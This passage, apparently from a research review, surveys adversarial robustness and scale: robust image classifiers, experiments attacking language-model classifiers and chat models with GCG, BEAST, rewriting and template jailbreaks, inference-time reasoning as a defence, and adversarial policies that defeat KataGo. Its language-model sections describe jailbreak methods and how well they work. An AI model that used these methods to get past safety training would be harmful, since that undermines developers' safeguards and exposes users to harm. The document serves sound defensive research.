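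| WideResNet, from 79 to 366 million parameters with more training compute | 6.9% → 6.3% | 28.4% → 26.3% | 4.1 → 4.2 |

The first row uses a 40-step attack and the others use AutoAttack. In each case robust error fell, but standard error fell by a larger proportion. The difference was negligible for the WideResNets and large when the transformer was trained on more images. Attacks therefore succeeded less often, but a growing share of the remaining errors were on attacked images.

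Invalid images partly explain why robust error fell by a smaller fraction than standard error. If about 10 points of robust error can't be removed, the extra images reduced the removable part from 33 points to 16, or by about half, while they reduced standard error by three quarters. Part of standard error may be irreducible too, in which case its removable part fell by more than three quarters and the gap is larger than these figures show.

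### The accuracy cost across 186 models

Scaling adversarially trained models has made them more accurate on ordinary images, but they are still less accurate than models trained without attacks. Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of all 186 robust models in four RobustBench categories with several reference points. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The last column leaves out comparisons that had to use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for the exact one.

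| Dataset and largest change | Models | Versus best ordinary model | Versus median ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels per pixel value | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness levels per pixel value | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
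| ImageNet, 4 brightness levels per pixel value | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The loss of accuracy is smaller against the weaker adversary on CIFAR-10, as the theory of conflicting features predicts. It is about twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. This could be because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per category, or because its categories are more similar to one another.

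Averages over all 186 models include some old or unusual ones. For example, a small CIFAR-10 network built to have provable guarantees is 55 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On average, the ten most robust models in the first category trail the best ordinary model by only 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, but by 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The accuracy gap has also narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and the best ordinary model's lead over them fell from 25 points to just under 14.

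A leaderboard comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary models often have different architectures from the robust ones, which exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Matching architectures removes that problem but leaves differences in training data, training length and other choices. Many of the matched ordinary CIFAR networks trained on the original 50,000 images, whereas some robust ones had tens or hundreds of millions of generated images. An ordinary network given the same images might be more accurate, in which case the matched comparison understates that loss. Just over half of the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one, and on CIFAR-100 only ten models have an exact match.

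Developers can also choose how much standard accuracy to give up for robustness, and RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy. But Wu, Song and colleagues found that giving up more standard accuracy doesn't always make a model more robust. When they raised the weight on stable answers in TRADES from 3 to 6, the smaller transformer's standard accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, and its robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.3% to 70.7%. This fits Pang and colleagues' argument that the usual loss can make a model too smooth. At least some of the drop in standard accuracy on the leaderboard is therefore avoidable, though these results can't show how much would remain with the best possible training.

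### Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test of scale, with over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared adversarially trained networks with roughly 20 million to 110 million parameters. Larger models generally had higher robust accuracy. Transformers were also more robust to types of perturbation not used in training when a few convolutional layers replaced the step that cuts the image into patches.

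Larger networks can also need a stronger attack during training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of one transformer design. The largest surpassed the medium-sized one when trained with a two-step attack, reaching 47.6% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered these transformers' standard accuracy by about 10 points. The paper also cites two adversarially trained Swin transformers. The larger one improved standard accuracy from 73.4% to 75.1%, but robust accuracy only from 46.8% to 47.4%.

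Scores have since risen considerably. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, a still larger Swin transformer with the MeanSparse modification, has 78.8% standard accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust figure may be too high, because MeanSparse's scores on both CIFAR datasets fell by more than two points under adapted attacks. It also isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 record, since the ImageNet adversary can change pixels by only half as much.

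The ordinary version of this transformer has about 200 million parameters, a fiftieth of the lower end of Bubeck and Sellke's speculative estimate for a robust ImageNet model, so its remaining errors aren't evidence for or against the estimate. Robustness improved with size, as their law would predict, but larger networks could also be more robust because they recognize objects better.

### Masks and corruptions compared with worst-case attacks

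Robustness improves much more with model size when nobody searches for a model's weaknesses. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 image models, most of them without any adversarial training. The models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests changed colours at random, covered pictures with semi-transparent shapes, inserted other objects, added corruptions such as blur and noise, or used artistic renditions of the same categories.

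The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. Models with more parameters usually had more training data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both effects together. In that fit, the same increases lowered the rate by 12.5 points and only 0.5 points, respectively. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images were slightly less resistant. Data quality could matter more than quantity, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images.

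These trends can't continue far beyond the models tested. The line for parameters alone reaches an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, and a model with that rate on these tests could still fail on others. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the slope doesn't show the effect of enlarging a single model and changing nothing else.

These tests measure a model's average error on altered images, whereas robust accuracy depends on its worst-case error. Their designers fixed the masks and corruptions without searching for the change that would fool a particular model on a particular image. Average and worst-case error can differ widely, as they did for Orhan's models. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work.

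Geometry helps to explain the difference. Suppose a model's error rate under heavy Gaussian noise falls from 50% to 10%. If the decision boundary is roughly flat near the original picture, as Ford and colleagues often found, the distance from the picture to the nearest error grows from zero to only 1.3 standard deviations of the noise. The noise itself typically moves a 224×224 colour image about 388 standard deviations. An adversary who knows the right direction therefore still needs only a tiny change, even though the model has become much more reliable under random noise.

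Fixed masks can reveal a gap between models and people. Zimmerli and colleagues showed masked pictures from ten easy categories to six people, whose average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the most opaque masks. At that opacity, even the best of five models tested misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognized. One of these models, a ResNet-50 trained on similar masks, came close to human accuracy. In further tests, networks trained this way coped with masks of new shapes, sizes and orientations but not with new colour schemes, so an adversary who could choose the colours could still exploit them.

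## Scaling experiments on language models

An adversary who attacks photographs may change each pixel by a few brightness levels, but text has no equally natural limit. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas rewriting every word may leave it unchanged. Researchers who study language models therefore choose perturbation sets whose edits, however large, don't change the correct answer.

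### What replaces a small perturbation

One such set leaves the text, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged. A string can usually be split into tokens in many ways, but language models train almost entirely on one standard split. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, fed models other splits of the same prompts in 27 languages. Scores fell by an average of 24% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 11% for a Qwen model of the same size and 10% for a Gemma model with 12 billion. Ghosh and Jyothi drew the splits at random, so the results measure average error over the set, and an adversary who searched for the worst split would do more damage.

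Howe and colleagues used a larger set, in which the adversary appends a short string of tokens to the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, explains that they chose this set because a spam email is still spam after someone adds a few tokens to it. In two of the tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore the appended text, so that text can't affect the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

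Howe and colleagues worked mainly with classification, where each input has a known correct label and a program can count the errors. In open-ended conversation, an attack succeeds if the model helps with a request that it should refuse, and the judge that decides this, usually another language model, makes mistakes. Small chat models also complicate comparisons across model sizes. Of the five Qwen2.5 chat models tested, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack, whereas even the smallest classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, was accurate on most of the classification tasks.

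### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues studied two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, and they tested models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every classifier on 20,000 examples of its task. The table shows the lowest pre-attack accuracy they measured for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

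| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
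| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

Howe and colleagues measured robustness with three attacks. RandomToken, the baseline, tries random strings. GCG uses the model's gradients to guide its search, so it needs access to the weights. BEAST needs only the model's outputs, and they ran it in a fast, relatively weak form. Each attack looks for a string that works on one input, which is easier than finding one that works on many.

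The attack success rate leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, so converting it into robust error requires multiplying it by the standard accuracy and adding the standard error. A model with 99% standard accuracy and a 5% attack success rate has a robust error of at least $1\% + 0.99 \times 5\%$, or about 6%.

### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. Robust error therefore fell from nearly 100% to below 24%, while standard error fell from 13.9% to 4.5%. The ratio of robust to standard error fell from about 7 to about 5, so on this task robustness improved slightly faster than accuracy, at least against an attack limited to ten steps.

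Other tasks did not follow this pattern. On spam, the attack success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on the Harmless task but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because Qwen2.5 was trained on a lot of text written by larger models, which may have passed on some of their robustness on simple tasks.

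Chance also had a large effect on robustness in the 2024 experiments. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models from several points in the last 3% of pretraining, and the resulting classifiers differed considerably in robustness. These and other random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The researchers attribute this to training having many possible solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, only some of which are robust, and to model size having little influence on which kind training reaches.

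Size helped most clearly in the Qwen2.5 chat models, where the attack success rate fell steadily as the models grew. Their developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests, and the trend resembles the one Howe and colleagues found in classifiers after a few rounds of adversarial training. Size may therefore help mainly when training also rewards robustness.

### How attack success grows with compute

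Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. With $a = 1.5$, which is within the range measured for GCG, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. An attack that succeeded 1% of the time then succeeds about 24% of the time.

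Attacking a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no harder to fool, because every step of the search runs the model. Howe and colleagues therefore measured attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the target. For Pythia, a given number of attack steps is then the same fraction at every model size. By this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack and often had a smaller $a$, but the effect of size on $a$ varied widely. The table gives the change in $a$ for each tenfold increase in parameters, from Howe and colleagues' fitted lines. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

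| Family and attack | Task | Change in $a$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia, GCG | Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, GCG | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, GCG | PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia, GCG | WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Harmless | −0.09 | 0.06 |
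| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Harmless | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.47 |

A negative number means that extra compute helps the attacker less against larger models. On film reviews, for example, a drop of 0.42 would reduce $a$ from 1.5 to 1.08, so ten times as much compute would raise a 1% success rate to 11% instead of 24%. But only two of the twelve lines fit well, and four slope in the opposite direction. For Qwen2.5, the task on which size helps depends on which of the two attacks is used.

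### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training inputs, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the ordinary training set. They strengthened the attack as training went on because the models soon learned to resist a fixed one. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds (1,000 attacked examples). With more rounds it fell below 5% at every model size. Standard accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

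Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given robustness, but they used more compute because each round takes more compute for a larger model. For instance, if a model ten times as large needs half as many rounds, it uses half as many attacked examples but about five times as much compute. A developer who pays human testers for attacked examples might prefer the large model, while one who generates them automatically might do better to train a small model for longer.

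This robustness carried over to some new attacks. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST. When the adversary inserted the extra tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model reliably resisted them. The models may have learned something close to "ignore strange text at the end", which larger models applied a little more broadly.

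Experiments that train models on a weak attack and test them on a stronger one have given conflicting results. In 2024, Howe and colleagues found that training against random tokens helped only the larger models resist GCG. In the later experiments, it helped small models more, reducing GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained little. Their explanation is that simple defences are enough to lower an attack success rate near 100%, but that larger models, already harder to fool, needed training against stronger attacks.

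### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues compared attackers with defenders by calculating how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted attack compute against adversarial training compute on logarithmic axes, the slope $s$ was below 1 at every model size they studied, which favours the attacker.

This slope combines with the exponent $a$ from the attack fit. Suppose that $s = 0.6$, an invented value, and that $a$ is still 1.5 after adversarial training. If the defender spends ten times as much, the attacker needs $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also spends ten times as much has 2.5 times the necessary compute. In general, when both sides multiply their compute by $k$, the odds of success grow by a factor of

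$$k^{a(1-s)}.$$

Here the factor is $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, which raises the success rate from 2% to 7.5%.

The defender can also switch to a larger model. In a model ten times as large, every round of adversarial training and every step of an attack takes about ten times as much compute. If the larger model were no more robust after the same number of rounds, both sides' compute would rise by the same factor. But larger models learn more from each round, so the attacker may also need more steps. If the attacker needs 1.5 times as many, the attack takes 15 times as much compute, while the defender's training takes only ten times as much. The success rate of an attacker with ten times the original compute would then fall from 2% to about 1.1%.

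This is why Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, even though attackers have it at any fixed size. Their prediction assumes that the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested and that the attacker uses the attack the defender trained against. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker inserted tokens in a new place. A method of adversarial training that uses less compute could improve the slopes for the defender, and they note that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training examples.

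The slopes compare how quickly the attacker's and developer's compute grows, not how much each uses in total. A developer does adversarial training once, but an attacker needs compute for every input. An attacker who needs only one success may therefore use far less compute than the developer, while one who needs thousands may use more.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

*Risk Under Pressure* measures robustness by the number of operations an attack performs, including those of any other models it uses, until it has succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives this number for three Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of operations per request, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The three attacks are GCG, one in which a second language model rewrites the request, and one that uses ready-made templates.

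| Parameters | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

GCG clearly took more compute against larger models, but mostly because larger models take more compute to run. GCG evaluates the target more than a hundred times per step, so the compute per step is nearly proportional to the target's size. The largest model is about 15 times as large as the smallest and took 20 times as much compute to attack, so its greater resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. This agrees with Howe and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes withstood similar numbers of attack steps. In the other two attacks, a judge model of fixed size uses part of the compute, so the total rises more slowly than the size of the target.

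An attacker can sometimes avoid the extra computation needed to attack a large model by searching for attack strings on a small model and using them on the larger one. Strings found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and further searching hardly raised that figure.

Training had at least as much influence as size. The same experiments tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each of three training stages. After the first stage, in which the model learned from example conversations, templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps. This rose to 67% after the second stage, which used preferences between answers, and to 90% after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The effort needed to reach 50% success fell by half between the first stage and the last. The later stages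 added training compute and made the model easier to attack, without changing its number of parameters.

Safety training had mixed effects on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reduced the success rate of rewritten requests from 98% to 75%, but barely affected template attacks and raised the success rate of GCG from 36% to 67%. The training used natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces strings that hardly resemble language. Tramèr and Boneh described a similar pattern, in which robustness to one kind of perturbation reduces robustness to another, but here the cause could simply be the choice of training examples.

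All these success rates are lower limits. The attacks ran for at most ten steps and did not adapt to each model's defences, and a language model judged the results. The comparison by size covers only three models from one family.

### A gain from capacity in in-context learning

The most direct theoretical support for scale comes from *Bigger Is Safer* and its analysis of in-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt. In its simplified setting, every task is to predict a number as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The prompt contains $N$ examples of the task, and the adversary changes the distribution from which the tasks come. If $\rho$ measures the size of this change and $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, a component that relates different parts of the prompt, then

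$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

The second term covers changes in the average task, and the third covers changes in how much tasks vary. When the second term dominates, a model with four times the capacity $m$ has the same guarantee against a change twice as large. In experiments on artificial tasks, the tolerable change grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. At that rate, increasing $m$ from 4 to 1,024 would multiply the tolerable change by about 12, compared with 16 in theory. Tests on 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the theory only qualitatively. In these tests, models had to be able to learn from examples before they could be robust.

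The theorem gives an upper bound on error, so it doesn't prove that small models do worse. It also covers only one layer of simplified attention, and $m$ is not the number of parameters. Developers usually enlarge language models by adding layers and attention heads while keeping the dimension of each head nearly fixed.

The adversary is also very different from one who appends text. In the theorem, the examples in the prompt still describe the new task correctly, so a model that learns well from them can adapt. An adversary who flips the labels of some examples gives the model false evidence about the task, which could mislead a model that follows its examples closely more than one that relies on what it learned in pretraining. An adversary who appends a string leaves the evidence intact but tries to make the model misuse it. Greater capacity could therefore help a model adapt to an unfamiliar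 task without helping it resist flipped labels or appended strings.

Larger models can also give an adversary more attacks to choose from. Howe and colleagues cite work by Anil and others, who filled long prompts with examples of bad behaviour and found that this attack worked better as the prompts grew longer. A model that accepts longer prompts has a larger perturbation set, so greater capability can make robustness harder to achieve even if the model's resistance to any given prompt stays the same.

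### Inference compute as a defence

Reasoning models can spend more computation on an answer by writing out intermediate steps first, which requires no new training or additional parameters. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested this form of scaling on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained them adversarially on the tasks tested.

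The benefit was clearest when the correct behaviour was unambiguous, as in arithmetic. It was weaker for harmful requests where the rules leave room for interpretation, because an attacker can look for a wording the rules seem to allow, and more reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule requires. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could target the reasoning itself, for example by getting a model to reason less.

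*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) disputes how far the gain extends. It confirms that longer reasoning can also protect smaller, openly available models, but notes that earlier tests counted only the final answer. If the attacker can see the intermediate steps, harmful content in them is also a failure, and more reasoning then made models less robust because each extra step is another chance to fail. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Hidden steps can cause the same problem if the model can act on them, for example by using software tools before it answers.

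Longer reasoning also makes each attempt more expensive for an attacker who has to query the model. But it raises the developer's costs on every ordinary request, whereas adversarial training costs the same no matter how much people use the model.

### How the results compare with the theorems

In the classification experiments, Pythia models were similarly accurate but varied in robustness, and increasing size alone did not reliably make them more robust. These results fit the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, in which ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the theorems cover shallow networks and small changes to numerical inputs.

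Neither data nor computation seems to be a fundamental obstacle to robustness against appended strings. Adding about a thousand attacked examples to 20,000 ordinary ones removed most of the vulnerability to the attack used in training. No comparable improvement is possible in the cryptographic tasks. Accuracy and robustness also need not conflict here, because the added text contains no information about the correct label, so a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. Consistent with this, standard accuracy stayed stable during adversarial training. Recognizing spam with a few extra tokens at the end may therefore belong to world 5, where an efficient method exists, although an attack success rate below 5% doesn't rule out failures that a stronger search would find.

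The geometric theorems are harder to test because the isoperimetric results and the universal law of robustness both depend on a distance between inputs. Researchers can count how many tokens differ between two texts, but this distance has little to do with meaning. These experiments also did not measure whether the models memorized noise in their training labels, which the universal law assumes they do.

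Robust error has no precise definition for open-ended conversation. An attacker may rephrase a request, translate it, spread it over several messages or embed it in a story, and nobody has specified which of the resulting prompts still count as the same request. Without a defined perturbation set, nobody can prove how much data a robust model would need, or whether such a model exists. A falling attack success rate means that the tested attacks work less often, but it doesn't measure how close a model is to being robust against every prompt an attacker could write.

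## Adversarial tests of superhuman Go programs

Unlike open-ended conversation, Go has rules that define exactly what counts as an attack. The adversary may play any legal move, and the attack succeeds if the adversary wins. The best Go programs are also far stronger than people, so testing them can show whether very high average performance brings robustness.

### Why Go is a favourable case

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones from the board by filling the last empty point touching it.

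KataGo, which David Wu created, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A tree search then plays out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it searches before each move. During training, KataGo plays against itself using this search, and the network learns to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game. The better network improves the search, which then produces better training games.

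Several features of Go should favour the defender. Developers can generate as many self-play games as their compute allows, and the rules determine the winner of each. An adversary has at most 362 options per turn (361 points and a pass), while an attacker adding tokens to a prompt has about 50,000 options for each token. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle in Go. Self-play also resembles adversarial training, since each side benefits from the other's mistakes, and idealized versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

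### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies, agents that learn to beat one particular opponent. Each agent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the agent searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. An untrained agent would lose every game to a strong opponent, so training started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper search as the agent improved.

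The first agent was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the agent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the agent lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new agent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the agent's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it first, as amateurs easily do. But for most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

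This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the attacking agent took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo by the original estimate and 10% by a later one. The agent loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

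People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the agent's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used cyclic attacks to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The agent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

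Wang and colleagues also describe parallel work by Timbers and others, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. Their agent won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. With that much search, the replica plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversarial agent won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the agent further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

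*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier agent it started from, as a share of the target's.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's share of compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
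| | | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| | New cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more hand-made positions | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | Last agent of the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
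| | | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on hand-made cyclic positions for a year and no longer lost to the original agent. It was still vulnerable to new cyclic attacks and to an unrelated one, the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's apparently dead groups survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

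In February 2024, David Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training data. Against the May 2024 network, the gift agent's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic agent's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic agent to this network and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The adaptation took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 GPU, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the network.

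Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternating between training KataGo against the latest agent and training the agent against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo, using 256 visits per move, soon won over 95% of games against the agent it had just trained on. Further training usually let the agent win again, at least when KataGo searched little. The agents all used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation largely from scratch.

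Over the nine rounds, training the agents to find new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist known ones took only 282. The last agent in the table's series was trained after KataGo's final round of defence, so KataGo was never trained against it.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. David Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group survives, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself. The project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the transformer as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

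The transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic agent and 2.5% to the original one, which had never played against a transformer. This is strong evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability, but it doesn't show that attacking a transformer takes little compute. The agent used 467% of the transformer's training compute in total, and adapting it took about 73%.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the original cyclic attack's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9% in a test based on 24 games with circular patterns. However, the paper didn't train a new agent against the hybrid network. KataGo's defense based on hand-made positions had also worked well against the original agent, but adapted agents defeated it.

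### What extra search bought

The undefended KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Search helped, but each tenfold increase reduced the agent's odds of winning by a factor of only about 2.2. If that trend continued, KataGo would need roughly $10^{14}$ visits per move to win 99% of games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so $10^{14}$ would take more than a thousand years. The agent used 600 visits and a much smaller network throughout, and more search didn't help it.

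The defences didn't consistently make search more effective against cyclic attacks. Based on the table's figures, a tenfold increase in search reduces the attacker's odds by a factor of about 3.8 for the December 2023 network, 2.0 for the May 2024 network and 1.8 for the last agent of the nine-round series. Tseng and colleagues also found that the defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest agents than to beat copies of themselves that used a fixed amount of search.

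Search worked far better against some other agents. The separately trained agent in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and another agent's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, suggests that such attacks keep the collapse too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Deeper search could then find it, but would help less when the network also misjudges most of the positions along the way, because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore. Longer reasoning in language models has a similarly uneven effect on attacks.

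### Why the network misses what amateurs see

One explanation is that self-play rarely produces the positions the attacks exploit. Suppose a certain kind of ring appears in one self-play game in a million. Misjudging it every time would barely affect KataGo's average results, but an adversary can try to create it in every game. A billion more self-play games would contain only about a thousand examples, spread over many variations.

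Self-play may also keep such positions rare. If both sides have the same blind spot, neither exploits it, so neither learns to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent with the same reasoning discourages exploration. Researchers already knew that self-play can fail to converge in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another. Earlier work had argued that real games such as Go become less like this as players improve, but KataGo, which beats professionals, loses to an agent that amateurs can beat.

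In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains why examples of ordinary groups are misleading for groups that form a ring. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players usually tell real eyes from false ones by checking who controls the neighbouring corner points. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for rings, whose eyes may look false and still keep the group alive. Rings are rare in the network's training data, so it applies patterns that work almost everywhere else.

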